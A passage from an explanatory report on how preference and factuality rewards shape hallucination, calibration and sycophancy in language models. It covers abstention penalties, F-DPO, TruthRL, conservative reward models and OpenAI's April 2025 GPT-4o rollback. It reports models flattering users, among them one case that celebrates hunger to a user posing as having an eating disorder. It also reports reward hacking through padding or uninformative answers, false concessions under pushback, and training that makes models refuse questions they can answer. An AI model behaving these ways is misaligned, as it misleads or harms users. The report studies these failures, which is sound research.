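This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Take t = 0.75, which makes the penalty 3 points, and a model with a confidence of 0.6. Its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At a confidence of 0.8 the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and it should answer. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

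Multiplying every score by 1 − t and then adding t gives an equivalent scheme, in which a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores t, and a wrong answer scores 0. Reflection's reward for Beam, which gives half a point for abstaining, is this scheme with t = 0.5.

### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The last three rows of the table apply the penalty formula to the post's figures, per 100 questions.

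| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstains | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score at t = 0.5 | −51 | −4 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts the newer model ahead. Per 100 questions, the newer model abstained on 51 more than o4-mini and gave 49 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer right ones. It was right on only 46% of the questions it did answer, so at a threshold of one half, where a wrong answer loses one point, it would still score below a model that always says "I don't know".

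Comparing these two models doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. They belong to different releases, and OpenAI does not say which change in data, reward or architecture made the newer one abstain more often. Reasoning ability alone is an unlikely explanation, because o4-mini also reasons before it answers and hardly ever declined. However, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the company's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and suggests that reasoning may help a model detect gaps in its knowledge.

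### Objections to the guessing argument

The theorem about grading concerns tests with right and wrong answers, whereas RLHF rewards whatever people prefer. A rater can prefer an honest "I'm not sure" to a wrong date, and OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to reward humility. Kalai and colleagues themselves count RLHF and DPO among the methods that have reduced hallucinations such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Benchmarks can influence RLHF indirectly when developers use scores to choose between versions of a model, but the paper includes no training experiment measuring the strength of this influence. The argument applies much more directly to training with verifiable rewards, where the grading scheme is often the reward.

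The incentive is also very small for birthdays, the paper's main example. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores on average less than 0.003 points more than abstaining, and by the covariance rule a difference that small hardly changes how often a model guesses. The incentive is much stronger when the model has a 30% or 40% chance of being right. But a base model already guesses, so it may continue to do so if the reward merely fails to discourage guessing.

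Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too crude, since a biography can contain one false sentence or ten, and a writer can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the question means. Most uses also have no obviously correct threshold, and the researchers accept that the chosen values may be somewhat arbitrary.

In practice, the penalty also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. In the earlier example, reward training raised a model's confidence from 70% to 92% on questions it got right 70% of the time. With t at 0.75, that model would answer these questions because its confidence implies an expected score of 0.68, but its true expected score would be −0.2. The loss of calibration that OpenAI measured in GPT-4 would therefore weaken the remedy that OpenAI's researchers now recommend, unless the training also restores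 calibration.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Training directly on the penalty formula does not seem to teach a model to adjust how often it abstains to the stated threshold. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct maths problems with a random threshold stated in each prompt and used Kalai and colleagues' penalty as the reward. Wrong answers became less common over 60 steps of GRPO. But the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too much even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. The ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve as the threshold rose.

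Wu and colleagues had more success when they asked the model to state a confidence p with its answer and left the decision to abstain to a simple rule applied afterwards. They averaged the reward over all thresholds between 0 and 1. With v equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is

reward = 2pv − p² = v − (p − v)²

The first term rewards being right and the second penalises misjudged confidence. If a model states confidence p and its true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest at p = q. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%.

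Wu and colleagues compared the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, with the ratio when the model answers everything. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard maths problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for their small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, abstaining multiplied the ratio by 2.2 for the small model and by 1.2 for GPT-5. When the models flagged doubtful steps in a solution instead of withholding all of it, the logarithms were 0.183 for the small model and 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

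These numbers measure improvement over each model's own starting ratio, and Wu and colleagues had trained their model on maths specifically to improve that ratio. The numbers therefore do not mean that a model with 4 billion parameters hallucinates less than GPT-5. The SimpleQA result is more surprising, because the small model had no training on factual questions. Its calibration error was still about the same as those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it got far fewer answers right. Some of the skill at judging its own answers that the model learned from maths seems to carry over to factual questions.

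Reinforcement learning may also leave usable confidence information in the critic, a second network that users never see. PPO trains the critic to predict the reward an answer will earn. When the reward is correctness, that prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right, and Wu and colleagues found it a strong baseline. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) instead uses pre-trained models to correct the confidence of post-trained ones. Before correction, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a calibration error of 21% on MMLU.

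Wu and colleagues' reward needs answers that a program can check. Leng and colleagues designed two variants of PPO for ordinary preference data, where nobody has marked the answers right or wrong. PPO-M retrains the reward model on copies of answers with random confidence scores attached, so that it prefers high confidence on the answers people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score before scoring the answer, compares the result r with a running average r̄, and pays

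r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.9, an answer that scores 1 point above the average gains another 0.8, and an answer 1 point below it loses another 0.8.

These are the results for Llama3-8B when it reasoned before answering, with calibration error first and accuracy in brackets:

| Questions | SFT | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
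| GSM8K | 0.44 (55%) | 0.26 (74%) | 0.19 (77%) | 0.15 (76%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.19 (71%) | 0.18 (74%) | 0.16 (73%) | 0.12 (72%) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.44 (42%) | 0.47 (41%) | 0.43 (44%) | 0.33 (47%) |

Across both models and all six sets of questions, PPO-C had a lower calibration error than ordinary PPO in all 24 comparisons, and PPO-M did in 23, with similar accuracy. A version for DPO also worked, cutting Mistral-7B's error on TruthfulQA with direct answers to 0.10, compared with 0.21 for ordinary DPO on the same extra data. At least at this size, preference training does not have to make a model overconfident if the developer changes what the training rewards.

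The remaining calibration errors are large, and on TruthfulQA even PPO-C left Llama's stated confidence about 33 points away from its accuracy. Both variants also use the reward model's preferences as a proxy for correctness. If the reward model gives a fluent falsehood an above-average score, PPO-C gives the policy extra reward for expressing high confidence in it.

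## Training on factual judgments instead of general preference

Developers can reward answers for being accurate instead of using a reward model trained on what people like. Several groups have tried this with the starting model held fixed, and some also trained the same model on general preference for comparison. Training on general preference often made long answers less accurate, while rewarding accuracy nearly always reduced errors, sometimes by more than half. In almost every case, though, another language model judged the accuracy.

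### Longer answers and unfamiliar facts

*FLAME* (Sheng-Chieh Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trained the base Llama 2 70B model with ordinary SFT and DPO, then checked the biographies it wrote of 183 people. The SFT stage used 3,200 instructions with answers written by people. For DPO, the SFT model itself scored answers on how well they followed the instruction, so this experiment tests a general reward rather than human raters. FActScore, an automatic checker, split each biography into single facts and looked for support in Wikipedia.

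| Model | Facts that are right | Right facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown five examples | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| After SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| After SFT and ordinary DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| After FLAME's version of both | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| Meta's Llama 2 chat model | 33.2% | 23.4 | 43.6 |

DPO made the model more helpful on general instructions, as measured by an automatic judge that preferred its answers to the SFT model's 73% of the time. It also made the biographies about 22% longer. The extra length added 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 wrong ones, so about 70% of the added facts were wrong. A model asked to say more about someone obscure soon runs out of correct facts. The ratio was almost the same for the step from the base model to SFT.

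DPO did not lower accuracy on every question set. On factual questions from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, it raised the share of correct facts from 38.6% to 41.6%. But it also increased the number of wrong facts per answer on all three sets that Lin and colleagues tested.

Meta's chat model, in the last row of the table, is the closest of the five to a production model. It wrote the least accurate biographies, even though fine-tuning had raised its TruthfulQA score. Training a model to reject popular misconceptions evidently does not stop it from inventing details about people who rarely appear in its training data. The comparison does not show how much of the decline in accuracy came from RLHF rather than SFT.

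SFT on accurate text can make a model less accurate, and length cannot explain why. In a pilot study with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Lin and colleagues gave the base model a search tool, which raised the accuracy of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on these biographies and another on biographies it had written unaided. The first copy was less accurate than the second, at 35.7% against 37.9%. Accuracy fell to 23.5% after DPO with the search-assisted biographies as the chosen answers and the unaided ones as the rejected answers. When the model had written both answers in each pair unaided and FActScore was used to rank them, DPO raised accuracy to 41.6%.

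The likely reason is that the better biographies contained facts the model did not have. Training on them teaches the model to state facts of that kind, whether or not it knows them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tested this idea more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that when a model cannot work out the answer to an unfamiliar training question, it can still lower its training error by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. It then makes the same kind of blind guess when a user asks it an unfamiliar question.

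Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The first was trained to give the right answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to say "I don't know" to questions the base model usually got wrong, and it said so more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random, and how often it abstained did not depend on familiarity. The effect therefore depends on matching "I don't know" to the questions that the particular model can't answer, and a human expert writing ideal answers has no way to tell which those are.

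This is consistent with InstructGPT, whose SFT model had the lowest hallucination rate on supplied texts. In a closed-domain task, the prompt contains the facts, so a good demonstration doesn't rely on knowledge the model lacks.

### FLAME's changes to both stages

Lin and colleagues changed both SFT and DPO, but only for instructions that call for facts. They had the SFT model separate these instructions, such as "give me a brief history of coffee", from others, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. For the factual instructions, they replaced the human answers in the SFT data with answers sampled from the base model. For DPO, they kept the ordinary preference pairs and added a second set based on factual accuracy. A checker with a search tool estimated the share of correct facts in each of four answers, and they paired the most and least accurate answers unless the two differed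 much in helpfulness.

On biographies, changing the SFT data improved accuracy more than changing the DPO data. Adding the factual pairs to DPO raised accuracy from 42.3% to 44.9%, while changing only the SFT data raised it to 46.3%. Making both changes raised it to 47.9%, with 6.5 fewer wrong facts and 1.3 more right ones per biography than the ordinary pipeline. Helpfulness did not suffer, since the automatic judge preferred the new model 51% of the time. A model trained on the factual pairs alone won only 41% of its comparisons with the ordinary DPO model.

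Even the improved model was less accurate than the base model with five examples in its prompt, although its output contained nearly twice as many facts. Scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA did not change significantly, so that test alone would not have revealed the loss of accuracy or the later improvement.

### Correcting the preference pairs

FLAME adds factual pairs but leaves the ordinary pairs unchanged, even when the preferred answer is false. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, correct such pairs directly. Their method, F-DPO, starts with a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs judged by people and by models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. The researchers also had a model write false versions of correct answers, then balanced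 the mixture to get 45,000 pairs.

F-DPO then swaps the two answers in any pair where the chosen one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. For example, if a rater preferred a lively answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital to a plain "Canberra", F-DPO makes "Canberra" the chosen answer. When both answers are factual or both are hallucinated, it keeps the original preference.

The last change is an added margin. Ordinary DPO looks at how much training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer y₁ and away from the rejected answer y₂:

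m = log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)]

F-DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β(m − λΔh))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and Δh is 1 if the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one hallucinated, and 0 otherwise. With Δh at 0 this is ordinary DPO. The push that a pair gives the model is proportional to σ(−β(m − λΔh)), so it fades as m grows. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100. If β is 0.1, an ordinary pair with m at 30 pushes with only about 5% of its maximum strength, because the model has largely learned it. A pair that sets a fact against a falsehood still pushes with more than 99%.

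The table gives hallucination rates on held-out prompts from the same collection.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

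Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO produced a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven, and a lower rate than the starting model in six. In the headline result, F-DPO cut Qwen3-8B's rate fivefold, from 42.4% to 8.4%. Ordinary DPO cut it to 30.2%, which is more than a third of that fall. For this model, adding the swapped labels alone to ordinary DPO only lowered the rate to 28.0%, while adding the margin alone lowered it to 15.0%.

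There are good reasons to doubt the size of these gains. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, counting any answer that scored below 5 out of 10 as a hallucination. Its grades correlated fairly well with human ones on a sample (0.8), but they reflected more than factual accuracy. When one model agreed to help a user break into encrypted communications, GPT-4o-mini gave the answer a factuality score of 1 for promoting illegal acts, and gave the F-DPO model's refusal a 9. Some of the improvement may therefore be better behaviour on harmful requests.

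The gain for Qwen3-8B also did not carry over to AlpacaEval's prompts, where the model's hallucination rate was 1.7% before training, 2.0% after ordinary DPO and 3.0% after F-DPO. TruthfulQA provides better evidence for F-DPO because its multiple-choice questions have fixed answers. Qwen2.5-14B answered 50.0% of them correctly before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

### Rewarding accuracy during reinforcement learning

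Unlike DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, reinforcement learning can judge what the model writes as it changes. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) ran perhaps the clearest comparison of rewards in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, with the same algorithm, GRPO, and changed only the reward. One reward was a language model's rating of general quality. Another, VeriScore, was based on the share of an answer's claims that a checker could support. The third, their own Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), is 1 if a checker finds nothing in the answer that contradicts a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise.

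The hallucination rates below are the share of wrong claims in long answers and the share of questions answered wrongly in short ones. The last column is the win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Long answers | Short answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO on factual pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| General quality reward | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
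| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Rewarding general quality made long answers slightly less accurate, as it did in FLAME. Chen and colleagues illustrate why with one answer whose score from the quality judge rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale when they corrected its factual error.

VeriScore reduced errors but made the answers worse to read. An answer with eight right claims out of ten scores 80%, and adding ten trivial truths raises the score to 90% without correcting the two wrong ones. The all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for padding, but it favours brevity because every extra claim could be wrong. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 30 claims is free of errors 21% of the time and one with 14 claims 49% of the time. In biographies, the trained model cut its claims from 30.0 to 13.6 on average, but the number of right claims hardly changed, from 8.8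 to 8.6, so the claims it dropped were mostly wrong. When the KL penalty was too weak, however, a model learned to give very short, uninformative answers.

An "I don't know" also earns the full reward, since it contradicts nothing, yet the model did not abstain every time. In the idealised solution from earlier in this report, this is because right answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and removes only the wrong answers. Suppose the starting model is right 30% of the time on a question, wrong 60% and abstains 10%. Without the wrong answers, it is right 75% of the time and abstains 25%. If it starts out right only 5% of the time, wrong 85% and still abstains 10%, it ends up abstaining on two thirds of its attempts.

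In actual training, the model also lost some right answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, it abstained 55.2% of the time after training. The published rates imply that its wrong answers fell from 71% of questions to 27%, and its right answers from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it abstained 27.5% of the time, and right answers fell from about 49% to 44%. When Chen and colleagues told the model to answer regardless, it did about as well as before training, so training had neither erased its knowledge nor taught it new facts.

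In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is Beam's scheme on a different scale. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with web pages, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B over the four sets, with abstention rates calculated from the other two rates.

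| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without documents** | | | |
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 15% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 22% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 49% |
| **With documents** | | | |
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 37% |

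The right-or-wrong reward, which treats an abstention as an error, produced the most right answers and eliminated abstentions. TruthRL removed well over half of the wrong answers. With documents, it gave more right answers than the untrained model but about eight points fewer than the right-or-wrong reward. Without documents, the share of right answers fell only one point below the untrained model's for Llama, but four points for Qwen2.5-7B, from 22.7% to 18.6%. The RLHF rows show no reliable benefit from training on general preference, but Wei and colleagues do not describe the preferences they used, so these results are weak evidence about RLHF in general.

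A developer can choose how cautious the model should be by setting the reward for abstaining. On CRAG with documents, a reward of −0.5 led to 15% abstentions and 27% wrong answers. A reward of +0.5 led to 34% abstentions and 16% wrong answers, but about seven percentage points fewer right answers. Wu and colleagues could not get a model to adjust its caution to a threshold stated in the prompt, so building one threshold into the reward looks easier.

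The quality of the judge matters at least as much as the size of the rewards. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule-based one, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. A rule that rejects correct answers because of their wording lowers the expected reward for answering compared with abstaining.

Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it can answer. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured this on questions that a model had answered correctly in at least seven of ten attempts. On TriviaQA, the model refused 8% of these before training, 10% after SFT, 14% after DPO and 18% after GRPO. On PopQA, the increase was much smaller, and GRPO caused no increase at all.

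### Reward models that hallucinate

Looking up every claim during training is slow and expensive, so developers may prefer a reward model that estimates accuracy without looking anything up. But a reward model is itself a fine-tuned language model, and it has to score claims its training didn't cover. Kang and colleagues found that its scores for unfamiliar answers follow the pattern of the unfamiliar examples in its training data, as other fine-tuned models' outputs do. It gave these answers high scores, whether or not they were true, when those examples were all correct, and low scores when they were all incorrect.

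A reward model does more harm by overestimating the chance that a claim is right than by underestimating it. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for each correct claim in an answer and took away 3 for each wrong one, so a claim is worth including only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. A claim with a 30% chance has an expected value of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.5, so the policy should leave it out. If the reward model puts the chance at 80%, it values the claim at +1, and training encourages the policy to invent more like it. If the reward model is too pessimistic, the user misses an occasional true claim.

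Their remedy is what they call a conservative reward model, which gives low scores to unfamiliar claims. They collect its training answers from the same base model that it is built on. Where that model lacks knowledge, its answers are mostly wrong and get low scores, so the reward model learns to associate unfamiliar claims with low scores. Answers from a stronger model would teach it the opposite, because many of them are both unfamiliar and right. Meta took a related precaution with Llama 2 by building its reward models from chat model checkpoints, but that only affects which claims are familiar to the reward model, not how it scores unfamiliar ones.

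Kang and colleagues compared a conservative reward model with a standard one trained on answers from GPT-3.5. They trained each on 10,000 answers per task, labelled by FActScore, and then used it to train Llama 2 7B with PPO. The standard reward model greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar subjects. The two policies produced about as many true claims as each other, but the one trained with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an SFT model described a small yellow dog and its owner, a boy called Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model replied only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

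The conservative reward model was also trained on answers much like those it would have to score, as a reward model is after a fresh round of feedback. The experiment does not separate this advantage from the effect of the model's pessimism.

### Who judged the facts, and how long training took

| Study | Judge during training | Judge of the results | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Automatic checker with search | FActScore | SFT and one round of DPO |
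| Chaduvula and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini; fixed answers on TruthfulQA | Three passes over 45,000 pairs |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-32B with web pages | GPT-4.1 models; fixed answers on GPQA | About 2,000 steps |
| Wei and colleagues | Language model with reference answers | Llama-3.3-70B with reference answers | Reinforcement learning on one question set |
| Kang and colleagues | Reward model trained on FActScore labels | FActScore | PPO, after 10,000 labels per task |

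None of these studies used expert fact-checkers to supply the reward. Their results support rewarding accuracy, but are much weaker evidence about rewarding human preference. A person with sources and enough time could do the checker's job, probably better on subtle points, but Anthropic's crowdworkers did little checking. Asking those crowdworkers for more comparisons is a different intervention from asking someone to look up each claim.

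In some automatic judging, the model being trained checks its own answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, had a model split its answers into facts, compare them with Wikipedia and rate how informative they were. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct facts in biographies rose from 49% to 56%. But the share of biography requests it answered fell from 84% to 79%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 73% to 59%, even though the reward was meant to discourage refusals.

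Short training runs were enough to produce the gains. Each of Chen and colleagues' runs took about 2,000 steps, with 16 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, or about 256,000 answers in all. OpenAI used the same number for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, so a reward for accuracy need not take a longer run than a reward for preference. Chaduvula and colleagues found that training on half of their data lowered Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate to 1.2%, the same rate as with all of it in that comparison. With a quarter of the data, the rate was 5.0%.

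Wei and colleagues also tested whether gains last over further rounds. After an initial DPO run, they built new preference pairs from factual judgments and trained again, four times in a row. The pairs taught the model to prefer right answers to wrong ones, and to prefer "I don't know" to wrong answers on questions it had never answered correctly. These are the averages over the same four question sets, with documents.

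| Stage | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DPO run | 41.0% | 51.1% | 8% |
| Round 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7% |
| Round 2 | 45.6% | 45.7% | 9% |
| Round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24% |
| Round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16% |

Most of the improvement came in the third round, when the model began to abstain much more often, and the fourth round reversed most of that gain. The reversal may be partly chance, since this was one sequence of rounds on one small model, but it resembles Wolf and colleagues' simulations, in which policies that continued from the previous round did worst.

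## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the reward for agreement

The experiments with factual rewards shifted training from what people like towards what is true. In April 2025 OpenAI unintentionally shifted it the other way by giving users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more influence over the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after the release started.

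Sycophancy overlaps with hallucination when a model confirms a user's false belief, and a factual test can catch that error. But a fact-checker may find nothing false in a response that calls a poor business plan brilliant or encourages someone to act on passing anger.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI explained the incident in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which give this sequence:

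| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published the first post |
| Friday 2 May | Published the second post |

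About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI wrote that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, describes an example from Bloomberg in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

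The failure was clear within two days of the full release, and OpenAI took about two more days to reverse the update. It could do this quickly because it still had the previous model, but training a less sycophantic one took much longer.

### What changed in training

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. It typically tests many small changes separately, then combines them into an update. Its reinforcement learning uses several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, and for answers that users like.

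The April update changed the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

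An invented example shows how changes that each look harmless can add up. Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 10% of its answers, β is 0.25, and the old reward scores flattering answers 0.4 below the rest. Training then cuts their share to about 2%. Now suppose three changes each raise the score of flattering answers by 0.2. With any one of them alone, training still cuts the share from 10% to about 5%. With all three, flattering answers score 0.2 above the rest, and training raises their share to about 20%.

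OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company did not publish an experiment that removed the ratings and kept everything else the same. The previous version behaved better, so the update as a whole clearly caused the problem, though how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good before the launch. In an A/B test, which gives a new model to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had not added a test for it to the launch process. It decided that the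 users' positive response outweighed the testers' doubts, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and so measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them. The over-optimisation experiments used a separate judge that could expose such a problem, but in this test the people who supplied the reward also judged the model.

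Users may also approve of an answer that harms them. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models and found rare cases in which a conversation undermined the user's ability to make decisions. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, the affected users at first rated those conversations positively. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

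OpenAI also disclosed that it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress rather than to block launches directly. After the incident, it said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a release, even when A/B results were good. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. These commitments matter when comparing later releases, because until then a new version of ChatGPT could apparently have hallucinated more than the last one without failing a formal check.

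### What people's choices reward

Eighteen months earlier, Anthropic researchers had described how human feedback can produce this behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet if asked. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected.

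To find out whether human preferences encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had published. GPT-4 judged which answer in each pair was more truthful, more polite, closer to the user's beliefs, and so on, for 23 features in all. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature contributed to people's choices:

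P(people choose A over B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here σ turns a score into a probability, and αᵢ is the weight of feature i. The variable φᵢ is 1 if A shows more of that feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. The model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, although authoritativeness predicted it better in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, but training can amplify an effect of this size. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which multiplies a behaviour's odds by about 2.6 when β is 0.25 and by about 11 when β is 0.1.

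Sharma and colleagues next compared truthful answers directly with agreeable ones. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote a short correction of each. They then had a model write a fuller correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive answer above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the fuller correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer scored highest 45% of the time.

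Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the fuller correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The setup favoured the false answers because each was the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. People seldom face such heavily selected arguments in ordinary use, unless the model was trained to maximise a similar reward.

### Which forms of sycophancy grew

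Training on these preferences increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model's feedback on a piece of work became more biased towards what the user liked, and the model repeated users' mistakes about poems more often. An older 52-billion-parameter model also gave more biased feedback during training and agreed more often with suggested answers, but showed no clear trend on the poems. Biased feedback was the only kind of sycophancy that increased in both runs, and it is also the closest to what GPT-4o's users complained about.

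When Sharma and colleagues instead used best-of-n sampling, picking the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model, the chosen answers agreed with users' wrong suggestions less often and repeated fewer of their mistakes. The same reward model can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on the kind of question and on how developers optimise against it.

Claude 2's reward model still often failed to select truthful answers when they were available. Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions from a model instructed to be sycophantic. A perfect judge of truth could find an answer that refuted the misconception about 75% of the time, but Claude 2's reward model picked one only about 25% of the time.

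All of these models were already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so some of the behaviour came from pre-training or supervised fine-tuning. Claude 2's reward model also learned from both human judgments about helpfulness and automatic judgments about harmlessness, so its results don't reflect human feedback alone.

### A condition for amplification and a correction

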